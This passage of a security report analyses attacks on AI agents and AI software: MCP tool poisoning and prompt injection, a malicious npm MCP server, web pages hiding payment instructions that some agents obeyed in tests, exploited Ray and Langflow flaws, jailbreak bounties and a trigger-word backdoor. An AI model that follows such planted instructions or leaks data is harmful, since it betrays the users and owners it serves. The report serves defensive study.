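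Invariant Labs introduced the attack as a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's server, but explained further down that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise reported that the demonstration didn't rely on a bug in the server. Invariant Labs said the attack would work on any agent using the server, whatever the model, but demonstrated it only with Claude 4 Opus.

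Willison's post *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes the attack as an example of his "lethal trifecta", because one server gave the agent private data, strangers' text and a way to publish. Users can avoid this combination by giving the agent access to only the repository it is working on. Invariant's own product could limit each session to one repository. This would stop the demonstrated theft, but it would also prevent an agent from copying a fix from one project to another.

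### postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, published its own MCP server on GitHub. Somebody copied the code and uploaded it as postmark-mcp to npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address.

The security company Koi noticed the change and reported it on 25 September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and said it had never published its server on npm before the incident. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record based on information from Google's open-source security team, also lists version 1.0.16 as malicious. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) says the case has no CVE.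 The CVE list covers mistakes in products, and this code was deliberately malicious.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. This did not remove copies already installed, so users had to uninstall them and replace any passwords they had sent by email.

Koi's account of the scale is much weaker than its account of the code. It said developers had relied on the package for months, but according to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025), the developer uploaded it on 15 September and added the malicious line two days later. Koi also estimated that 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in use, and assumed that each belonged to a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails daily. The package had only 1,643 downloads in total, some presumably of harmless versions.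 Automated systems also download npm packages, so the estimate of 300 organisations may be far too high.

Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Its altered code copied emails and would have done so whichever program sent them, so the theft did not depend on the model. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Security Problems for AI Agents*, argues that MCP servers have inherited the familiar problems of the sites that distribute them, including malicious uploads and stolen developer accounts.

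### OX Security's case against the protocol

The most contentious disclosure of 2026 was OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published on 15 April, which called a basic design decision in MCP itself a critical vulnerability. Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), which most MCP applications build on, start a local server by running whatever command appears in the settings, without checking whether it starts an MCP server.

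This is harmless when Ana writes the settings on her own computer, but OX looked at applications in which other people could write them. One, GPT Researcher, let users supply the command for a custom MCP server. OX entered an ordinary operating-system command instead. GPT Researcher reported an error because no MCP server had started, but the command had already run, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. OX said it had also run commands on six companies' live services, made more than 30 private reports and obtained 10 CVEs rated high or critical.

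OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic answered that running the command was expected behaviour and said "we do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher used, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later revised its security policy to warn developers to use this way of starting servers with caution, and said that developers were responsible for making it safe. The coverage includes no separate statement from the foundation that had taken over the protocol.

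Anthropic's answer makes sense for a desktop application whose owner edits the settings, but not for a website where a stranger can supply the command without the server owner's approval. OX also claimed that prompt injection could run commands in the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf without a click from the user. If so, those tools also lacked the approval that Anthropic relied on.

OX wanted Anthropic to add a command allowlist to the SDKs so that every application built on them would benefit, Miki (2026) reported for the Japanese technology site @IT. Otherwise, tens of thousands of developers would have to find and solve the same problem. But an allowlist might not solve it. Many users start servers with npx, which downloads and runs packages from npm. Blocking npx would break many existing setups, while allowing it would let an attacker run a malicious package. Flowise, a tool for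 building AI applications, had added its own filter, but OX bypassed it.

The ten CVEs are good evidence that several applications let strangers run commands. The disagreement over whether the protocol is also at fault is about who should have prevented this. Miki found no other expert making the same criticism at the time. Smimite praised the report in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* but considered its finding narrower than the headline suggested.

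OX's headline cited 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* attributes 73 million downloads to Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP, a total of 152 million. If that is how OX reached its figure, it counted some installations more than once, because LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on Anthropic's code. Downloads also include updates and automated copies. OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers, fewer than 4% of the 200,000 it estimated.

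Other disclosures in 2026 combined two older problems, flawed code and prompt injection. Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, received three CVEs in January, according to gentic.news. They included a path traversal error that an attacker could exploit by misleading the model through prompt injection.

When the start-up AIR launched publicly in September, it announced *Plugin4Shell*. AIR said attackers could replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one in four leading coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, even though the agents checked each plugin's digital fingerprint. It told users to update their agents because plugin marketplaces could not fix the flaw. If AIR is right, flaws in the checking code can defeat the checks for changes that Invariant Labs had recommended against rug pulls.

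### What the ecosystem scans count

In November 2026, OX published a scan of 542,207 software components from npm, PyPI (the main site for Python packages), MCP servers and agent skills. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers.

The 22% is a share of the MCP servers OX flagged, not of all MCP servers. If OX scanned 10,000 servers and flagged 100, then 22 servers, or 0.22% of the total, would contain such instructions. If it flagged 2,000, the figure would be 440 servers, or 4.4%. Infosecurity Magazine gives neither the number of MCP servers OX scanned nor the number it flagged, so readers can't calculate the overall share from its article. They can't use the total of 542,207 either, because it includes ordinary software packages.

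OX also concluded that manipulation through text was more common than malicious code in some ecosystems. For MCP servers, OX compared the 22% with another 16% that ran code during installation or loading. Malicious code can also run only when someone uses the tool, as it did in postmark-mcp, so that server would have counted in neither group. OX could not verify the code of the 67% of servers that ran on their publishers' computers. OX could presumably still read their descriptions, so hidden instructions were easier to find than hidden code.

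OX found that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it saw, so rejecting later changes would not protect anyone from them. This suggests that rug pulls are less common than servers that are malicious from the start, though some servers may have turned malicious before OX first looked.

Scans of skills give clearer totals:

| Scan | Examined | Flagged | Judged malicious |
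|---|---|---|---|
| OX | 542,207 components of four kinds | Not given for MCP servers | Not given for MCP servers |
| Noma | Hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills | About one in four MCP servers could run code | Not measured |
| Snyk | About 4,000 skills | 1,467 with any security flaw | 76 harmful payloads, confirmed by people |
| ESET | Nearly 900,000 skills | About 25,000 | Over 3,000 blocked |

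The security company Noma counted what tools were able to do, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). A server that runs code may be doing what a programmer wants. Noma also found that half of the servers able to send data out could also read both private data and text from untrusted sources. This combination is known as the lethal trifecta, but its presence doesn't show that anyone has attacked those servers.

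Snyk, which owns Invariant Labs, found flaws, including careless handling of passwords, in 36.82% of the skills it scanned. Human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, which would be about 1.9% of the skills if each was in a different one. *Technical Report* (2026), which seems to describe the same scan, reports critical problems in 13.4% of skills and says at least eight skills confirmed as malicious by hand were still publicly available when it was published. ESET blocked about 0.3% of the skills in its much larger scan, based on figures in *Live in the Future*. The two companies may have used different definitions or looked at different sites.

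Zhao and colleagues' scan of model files also flagged more files than were malicious. OX's 22% would be more informative if people had reviewed a random sample of the flagged servers to see how many were malicious. MCPTox can't be used to estimate that share, because its researchers wrote the malicious descriptions to test how models would react.

### What the disclosures changed

The clearest changes are in individual programs. Both mcp-remote and MCP Inspector received fixes, and Anthropic also improved the Inspector's documentation. OX's reports led to patches in several applications and a new warning in Anthropic's security policy, but Anthropic did not change how the SDKs start servers.

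Changes to the protocol are harder to credit to vendors. According to MCP Playground Online, new rules in 2026 require clients to check which service issued a login response. This stops an attacker from making a client mistake one login service for another, but it doesn't stop a model from following malicious instructions in a tool's description.

Hosts have only partly adopted the protections Invariant Labs recommended. AIR's report indicates that four coding agents check plugins for unexpected changes, as package managers did long before MCP existed. Help Net Security reported in May 2026 that some hosts still fetched the newest version of a server every time an agent loaded it. A rug pull like the one in postmark-mcp would reach users of those hosts automatically.

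Registries, the sites that list MCP servers, still vary in how they vet submissions. OX recommends GitHub's official registry because it verifies its sources, but nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted submissions without vetting them, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*.

Invariant Labs had its widest influence on vocabulary. MCPTox adopted the term "tool poisoning", and OX and Noma also use Invariant's terms. Invariant defines tool poisoning as a kind of indirect prompt injection, so readers could mistake the new name for a new weakness. The separate name is still useful because the defences differ. A host can show a tool's description to the user once and reject later changes, but it can't ask someone to approve every GitHub issue or email before the model reads it.

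## Evidence that disclosed flaws were exploited by attackers

Attackers have broken into servers through published flaws in AI software. The best-documented cases involve Ray and Langflow, two open-source programs with ordinary security errors such as a missing login check. Criminals have also tried prompt injection, but researchers tracking these attempts have not identified anyone who lost money or data to one.

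### What counts as exploitation

The most direct evidence is a compromised machine on which an investigator finds an intruder's program or a record of their commands. But the intruder may have got in without using the flaw, for example with a stolen password. The machine may also be a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers.

Attack traffic is easier to collect, but it shows only that somebody tried. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that 275 internet addresses sent requests matching an attack on Langflow over 13 days in August. CrowdSec, a security company that pools data from its users' machines, says it can't confirm that any attempt succeeded. There may also be fewer attackers than addresses, since one person can use many. Of the 251 addresses that CrowdSec examined more closely, 157 belonged to Amazon's cloud computing centre in Dublin.

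Victims sometimes publish incident reports, as Aqua Security did after attackers released a malicious version of its security scanner, Trivy, in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), the break-in probably also led to malicious copies of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models. Victims usually know more than outsiders, but they may not know how the intruders got in, and they have reasons to play down the damage.

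CISA keeps a public list called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) and sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix the flaws on it. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation and often publishes no details. When it added a Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, in August 2026, nobody had publicly explained how attackers were using it, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026). CISA also listed malicious code that attackers had planted in Trivy, so an entry doesn't always mean that attackers exploited a disclosed flaw.

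A flaw's absence from CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it. One flaw that CrowdSec tracked was still missing from the list eight days after the company first saw an attempt to exploit it. CISA also lists only flaws with a CVE, which excludes most jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### ShadowRay

Ray spreads AI work across a cluster of computers, which runs any program a user submits as a job. Ray did not require a password, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page could run their own code on it.

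In late 2023, the security consultancy Bishop Fox, the researcher Sierra Haex and Protect AI reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Oligo Security credits all three parties without specifying who found which flaw, and says Anyscale fixed four. Anyscale disputed the fifth, Ray's lack of a password check (CVE-2023-48022).

Anyscale argued that Ray was meant to run users' code and that its documentation told operators to keep clusters on a closed network. It planned to add access controls later but said they were complicated and might break existing systems. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces the CVE record, which includes Anyscale's position that the report was "irrelevant". Anthropic later made a similar argument when OX Security criticised MCP.

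In practice many operators did not. Oligo found that official setup instructions encouraged people to make the control page available on every network connection, which could expose it to the internet. The dispute also made the flaw harder to notice. It had a CVSS score of 9.8, but many security scanners ignored CVEs marked "disputed", and Google's database of open-source flaws initially left it out.

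Oligo published evidence of attacks on exposed Ray clusters on 26 March 2024. Ray keeps a history of the jobs it has run, so Oligo could read the intruders' commands. The intruders had installed cryptocurrency miners, opened reverse shells and copied scrambled passwords. Oligo also found that they could have read keys to companies' OpenAI, Stripe and Slack accounts, though this doesn't prove that anyone used the keys.

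The number of victims is much less certain. Oligo reported "thousands" of compromised servers and "hundreds" of compromised clusters. The two figures are compatible, because a cluster contains many machines, but neither is a count of companies. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that attackers had exploited the workloads of "thousands of companies".

Oligo also estimated that the affected machines and computing power might be worth almost $1 billion. It cited Amazon rental prices of up to $858,480 a year per machine. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Oligo did not publish the number of machines or the average price it used, and the estimate does not measure what victims lost.

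No one outside Oligo seems to have checked these totals. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, cites only Oligo for its dates and description. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* also relies on Oligo's disclosure. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, but it published the intruders' network addresses and some of their commands, so other investigators could look for them on their own systems.

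*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described new attackers who were still exploiting the flaw and used Ray's own scheduling system to spread mining software to every machine in a cluster. The attackers stored their code on GitLab, a code-hosting site, until Oligo reported them and GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025. They had moved to GitHub by 10 November, and when that page was removed a week later, they opened another the same day.

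Lumelsky and Elbaz also reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, but they acknowledged that some were honeypots and said they had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised.

### Langflow and other AI software on the exploited list

People use Langflow to build AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. They often store keys for AI models and databases in it, so a break-in can give attackers access to other systems. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that CISA first warned of attacks on Langflow in May 2025, when attackers were exploiting CVE-2025-3248. By 27 August 2026, six Langflow flaws were on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list.

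Aviral Srivastava found one of the six flaws, CVE-2026-33017, while checking how Langflow's developers had fixed CVE-2025-3248. It was the same kind of error in a different part of the program, and it let outsiders run code on a Langflow server without logging in.

In June 2026, the security company Sysdig watched one intruder use Srivastava's flaw together with CVE-2026-55255, which let a logged-in user run another user's agent. The intruder put most of their effort into Srivastava's flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). CISA listed CVE-2026-55255 12 days after Sysdig first saw someone exploit it.

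*Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768. *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that attempts to exploit Langflow continued in October.

CISA has listed other AI software too. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that CISA added LiteLLM in early September. Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026) reported that CISA added MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images, in November. The MONAI Label flaw was a path traversal error, the most common type in huntr's reports on AI software.

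In the table, a dash means that the coverage cited here does not name the finder.

| Software and flaw | Finder | Public evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex, as part of a set of five | Compromised machines |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | — | CISA warning, May 2025 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Aviral Srivastava | Attacks seen by Sysdig; KEV, March 2026 |
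| Langflow, CVE-2026-33497 | A GitHub user, r00tuser111 | Attack traffic |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-55255 | — | Attacks seen by Sysdig; KEV, July 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | — | KEV, August 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0768 | — | Press report, September 2026 |
| LiteLLM | — | KEV, September 2026 |
| MONAI Label | — | KEV, November 2026 |
| Marimo (a programming notebook), CVE-2026-39987 | — | Attacks seen by Unit 42 |

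Security companies found or helped find the Ray flaws. Named individuals whose employers are not given found two of the Langflow flaws. None of the named finders is identified as an academic. For Langflow, security vendors contributed most clearly by detecting the attacks.

0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* also lists GPUStack, MLflow and the automation tool n8n among products with exploited flaws, but it combines CISA's list with other reports. The tracker's list of product names doesn't show whether the MLflow flaw attackers used was one of the several critical ones Protect AI publicised in 2024.

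AI software is still a small part of the KEV list. CISA added 324 flaws between 1 January and 27 November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). At least five of them, or about 1.5%, were in AI software (three in Langflow, one in LiteLLM and one in MONAI Label). The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the count leaves out Langflow entries whose dates are unclear.

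### Prompt injection by criminals

Criminals are clearly interested in attacking AI agents. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that total mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%, while discussion of AI in general rose by 45%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were also developing tools to attack AI agents.

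A tool offered for sale may not work. One seller on a forum Bitsight monitored claimed that an AI hacking tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but Bitsight couldn't verify this. The tool made AI models search for weaknesses in other people's systems and was not for prompt injection. It accessed the models with stolen keys, so the owners of the keys paid the bill.

Attempts at prompt injection are better documented. Google searched a public archive of web pages for hidden instructions to AI models and found that malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), these included attempts to steal keys, delete files and manipulate search results. Other instructions were pranks, such as telling the model to tweet like a bird. Neither Google nor the security company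 Forcepoint, which did its own search, found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Forcepoint described ten prompt injection payloads from live websites. One contained instructions for AI agents to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint called it "weaponized" because the instructions were so specific, but did not report that any agent had made the payment.

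Zscaler found a website that offered a Python package and hid instructions for AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. In an isolated test environment, Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool and tried it with 26 language models. Four of them paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but never the amount the website requested, so there is no confirmed loss.

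In a real attack on Langflow reported by Sysdig, an intruder prompted other people's agents to leak their keys. But the intruder had already gained control of those agents through an ordinary access-control error and could instruct them directly.

Confirmed losses may be rare partly because victims don't notice. Mining software slows a computer and leaves a program behind, but an agent that sends out a private file may leave only what looks like a normal web request. Criminals also have simpler options, such as publishing malicious tools and waiting for people to install them, as happened with postmark-mcp and some models on Hugging Face. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of malicious agent skills ESET blocked rose about fivefold in the first half of 2026.

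### Whether publication helped attackers

The dates for three flaws point in different directions:

| Flaw | Details published | Public exploit code | First observed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Late 2023 | Date not known | 5 September 2023, before publication |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | None when attacks began | About 20 hours after publication |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33497 | 20 March 2026 | In the advisory itself | 19 August 2026, 152 days after publication |

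Publication almost certainly helped the attackers who used CVE-2026-33017. Sysdig concluded that they had built their attack from the advisory, which was very detailed. According to Techzine, they began scanning for vulnerable servers 20 hours after publication, broke in within 21, and were collecting passwords and databases after 24. They may instead have found the flaw as Srivastava did, by studying the earlier fix, but this is less likely.

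Langflow users may also have had no finished fix to install. Techzine told them to upgrade to Langflow 1.9.0, which CrowdSec says came out on 14 April. That was four weeks after the advisory and six days after CISA's deadline for federal agencies. Until then, operators could protect themselves by blocking access to the vulnerable part of the software.

The advisory for CVE-2026-33497 included a working one-line attack, and CrowdSec saw no attempts to use it for five months. But CrowdSec only began looking for this attack on 3 August, so it could easily have missed earlier attempts. The first one it saw came five weeks after someone added a test for the flaw to Nuclei, a popular free scanning program. The test may have prompted the attacks, since it saves people the work of writing their own, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

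Attackers exploited the flaw in Ray before anyone disclosed it. Oligo found a reverse shell dated 5 September 2023 in a cluster's job history. Keeping the flaw secret would not have stopped those intruders, and it would have left operators exposed. Oligo's publicity in 2024 or the growing number of exposed servers may have attracted the new groups that appeared later.

Delaying disclosure is most justified when a fix is not ready and attackers don't yet know about the flaw. Even a few weeks would let careful operators update first. But delay protects open-source software less than a company's private code, because anyone can study the code change that fixes the flaw. Withholding details also makes it harder for defenders to recognise an attack or check that a fix works.

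A reasonable compromise is to announce the flaw, the affected versions and any temporary protection when the fix is released, and to publish a working attack some weeks later. If attackers are already using the flaw, the warning should come immediately. This approach would have helped Langflow's users in March 2026. It would have done less for Ray's users, who needed either a password check from Anyscale or scanners that reported the disputed CVE.

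### The share of flaws with signs of exploitation

Nobody keeps a full list of the flaws that vendors have disclosed in AI software, so the share that attackers have exploited can only be estimated roughly. Feng and colleagues' collection contains 1,061 reports from huntr, so 1,000 is a convenient but probably low figure for the total. About 15 AI flaws show some public sign of exploitation: the Ray flaw, the six Langflow flaws on the KEV list, two more Langflow flaws with reported attacks, and one flaw each in LiteLLM, MONAI Label, Marimo, GPUStack, MLflow and n8n.

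The share of vendor-disclosed flaws with public signs of exploitation would be 1.5% if vendors had disclosed all 15, and 0.1% if they had disclosed only the Ray flaw. The true share is therefore probably about 1% or less.

Some of huntr's 1,061 reports may not concern AI software, which would make the estimate too low. Counting the many other flaws that huntr and other vendors have published would lower the estimate. The share that attackers have actually exploited could be much higher, because security companies can recognise an attack only if they know what to look for, and they are unlikely to watch for attacks on most small AI tools.

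## Whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability

Most jailbreaks have no CVE, so they wouldn't appear on CISA's list of exploited flaws even if criminals used them every day. Under the current CVE rules, a weakness counts as a vulnerability if an attacker can use text to extract someone else's data, but usually not if it only lets a user obtain forbidden text. Major AI developers mostly make the same distinction, although some pay for jailbreak reports through separate programmes.

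### The test in the CVE rules

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also as a set of conditions that allows the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The second definition is broader, and the argument about jailbreaks is largely about whether a model's content rules are a security policy.

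Four other rules bear on AI:

- CNAs should not count behaviour that has no security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system less available.
- They should not count the bypass of a defence that is imperfect by nature, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its code contains a specific vulnerability.
- They must not decide a case solely on the ground that the technology is AI.
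- If they still can't decide after a reasonable effort, they should issue an identifier.

The CVE Program has been working on more detailed guidance for years. At a 2024 workshop, its board looked at examples of AI "vulnerabilities" and found no reason to exclude flaws in large language models from the CVE list (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2024). That December, a board member warned that outside organisations might settle the question if the programme didn't (CVE Program, 2024). By October 2025, a working group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and errors in loading model files. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

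### Four cases

The path traversal flaw in MLflow clearly counts as a security vulnerability, because it breached confidentiality in a named program and an update fixed it. That people use MLflow for AI doesn't change this.

A data leak through indirect prompt injection also counts as a security vulnerability. CVE-2024-3303 describes a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and developing code, that let an attacker extract private data through prompt injection. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, keeps a copy of the record, which lists the affected versions and the three releases that fixed the flaw. The attacker used only text, but the result was an ordinary breach of confidentiality. EchoLeak received a CVE on the same basis. Getting an email past Copilot's injection classifier would probably not have qualified on its own, because such classifiers are imperfect by nature.

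Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write instructions for a petrol bomb. The user gains no access to anyone's account, and the chatbot keeps working for everyone else. Refusal training is also an imperfect defence, so two of the rules count against issuing an identifier. A CNA could still argue that the developer's content rules are an implicit security policy, and the rule on doubtful cases would then favour issuing one. Instructions for a biological weapon are far more dangerous than most path traversal errors, but the danger is to people outside the product, so the seriousness of the harm doesn't settle the matter.

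The last case has no attacker. A shop's AI assistant that invents a refund policy has made a costly mistake, but nobody has exploited anything. An agent that deletes the only copy of a contract while tidying a folder is harder to classify, because the owner has lost data. Under the CVE rules, CNAs are to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, including those with surprising effects on security. If the product lets the agent delete files without asking by default, that setting might qualify, but the model's poor judgment would not.

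### Arguments for including jailbreaks

One argument for counting a jailbreak as a vulnerability is that it defeats a safeguard the developer promised. The CVE rules give this some support. They normally exclude physical attacks, but include them if the vendor claims the product resists them, for example by erasing its data after several failed logins. Similarly, if a school buys a chatbot because its maker promises that pupils can't get sexual content from it, a pupil who gets some has defeated a feature the school paid for.

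The argument is weaker for a general chatbot whose developer admits that its safeguards sometimes fail. It might still apply to DeepSeek R1, because Cisco's attack program succeeded on all 50 requests, so a CNA could call the model's safeguard fundamentally ineffective. But the CVE list would then include only the worst safeguards, and each entry would cover a whole safeguard instead of a particular prompt.

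Users may also need a warning. Companies running their own copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, could have added a filter if they had been warned about the old public jailbreak that FAR.AI used on it. The security company Zafran argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that the lack of identifiers for AI problems delays fixes after discovery. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* counters that CVEs already create too much noise. Separate alerts for each of the 130 techniques in 0DIN's catalogue that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 would have given its users little more information than a single warning.

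Researchers also want legal protection. Many disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test a product in good faith. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, a tester may not know whether the promise applies. Testers also risk losing their accounts. These risks are a good reason to write broader policies, but a developer can protect people who report jailbreaks without calling the jailbreaks vulnerabilities or assigning them CVEs.

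### Arguments against including them

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVEs to models. It compares a jailbroken model to a database that answers a malicious query. The database works as designed, and the mistake is in the application that passed on the query without checking it. NVIDIA therefore wants CVEs to cover the application or the software that loads the model, where developers can fix something specific.

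The CVE rules allow an identifier whether or not a fix exists, which weakens the objection that a jailbreak often has no single defect to fix. Deciding how many identifiers to issue is harder. HiddenLayer reported that the Policy Puppetry technique worked on 21 models. When a CVE Numbering Authority isn't sure whether products share the vulnerable code, it should give each product its own identifier, so this one technique might need 21. But one round of retraining could stop it and dozens of other techniques on the same model, which would be a reason to give all those techniques a single identifier.

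NVIDIA adds that every model is open to jailbreaks, so a CVE would only repeat what people already know. But Cisco's tests of closed models showed that some are much more vulnerable than others. A buyer would want to know about these differences, although a well-documented test would explain them better than a CVE, which only records that a flaw exists.

The same prompt can also work on one try and fail on the next. Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests and found that some apparent successes would have happened without a jailbreak. Indirect prompt injection is unreliable too, but can still receive a CVE. Researchers can account for this uncertainty by reporting the number of attempts and the success rate without the jailbreak.

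A CVE record for a jailbreak could state when the attack worked, because the CVE rules accept dates as well as version numbers. This would address some people's objection that a hosted model has no clear version, since its developer can change it without renaming it. Downloaded models don't have this problem because their files stay the same.

The best objection to counting a jailbreak as a security vulnerability is that the harm lies in the content the chatbot produces. A petrol bomb recipe doesn't expose the chatbot's other users or damage the computer it runs on. Most people who rely on CVE alerts are responsible for keeping software secure, and they usually can't do much about the recipe.

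NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has poisoned during training to give it a backdoor. The same reasoning would cover the altered copy of Phi-3 in which HiddenLayer's researchers used a trigger word to switch off refusals. Like a jailbreak, that backdoor produces forbidden text, but it exists only in one altered file, which users could identify and replace.

### What AI vendors accept

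*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. The researchers took the companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for each one's policy. They found policies for 168 companies, some little more than a contact address, and no reporting channel for the other 96. Only 48 policies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers sorted the relevant passages by topic and used archived pages to trace changes up to August 2025.

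The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types of problem:

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Copying a model without permission | 9 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

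Eight of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them. The other 157 policies did not mention jailbreaks by name. A successful jailbreak usually produces harmful output, which ten vendors accepted, so a researcher might get a better response by describing what the model did than by calling it a jailbreak.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as silent because their policies didn't address AI flaws. One of them, Cursor, had still fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another 103 vendors were classed as "restrictive", but only seven of these had explicitly rejected AI reports. The rest had no reporting channel.

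Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI problems of all kinds. Eight said the security impact was too small or too hard to demonstrate, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned results that others couldn't reproduce, four said the risk was low, and two said they couldn't fix the problem. On jailbreaks specifically, Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all of them may be impossible.

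### Practice at four large developers

OpenAI (2025) became a CVE Numbering Authority for its own products but excluded jailbreaks, invented facts and "policy bypasses" from its CVE policy, asking people to report them through its safety channels instead. The alternative channel that Piao and colleagues examined paid no rewards, though OpenAI has run separate contests with cash prizes for universal jailbreaks on biological subjects.

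OpenAI also says it will generally not issue CVEs for flaws on its own servers. This policy covers far more than jailbreaks. An attack like Zenity's on ChatGPT, which could expose a company's private files, would usually get no CVE. But Microsoft publishes CVEs for some cloud flaws even when customers don't have to do anything, as it did with EchoLeak, and Google announced a similar practice in 2024. Equally serious leaks can therefore have very different public records, depending on which company's assistant had the flaw.

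Anthropic is the most welcoming of the four towards jailbreak reports. It says in its policy that it will "actively seek any reports on model safety concerns", and it expanded its bug bounty to find universal jailbreaks. This makes commercial sense for a company that advertises its safeguards. The bounty also avoids the counting problem, because Anthropic can pay for a technique that broadly defeats its safeguards without deciding how many vulnerabilities the technique represents.

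Google sends many misuse problems to a separate abuse programme, on the grounds that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI flaws. It also changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in Piao and colleagues' sample, mostly to adjust rewards and how it assesses reports.

### 0DIN's price list

Outsiders can also sell jailbreaks to 0DIN, which has the backing of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* lists four levels of severity:

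| Severity | Reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 | Getting past a refusal with one message, with no data leak |
| Medium | $2,500 | Attacks over several messages; attacks that work on different companies' models |
| High | $5,000 | Leaks of training data or private documents; misuse of an agent's tools |
| Severe | $15,000 | Running code on a server; leaks between customers; chains of jailbreaks |

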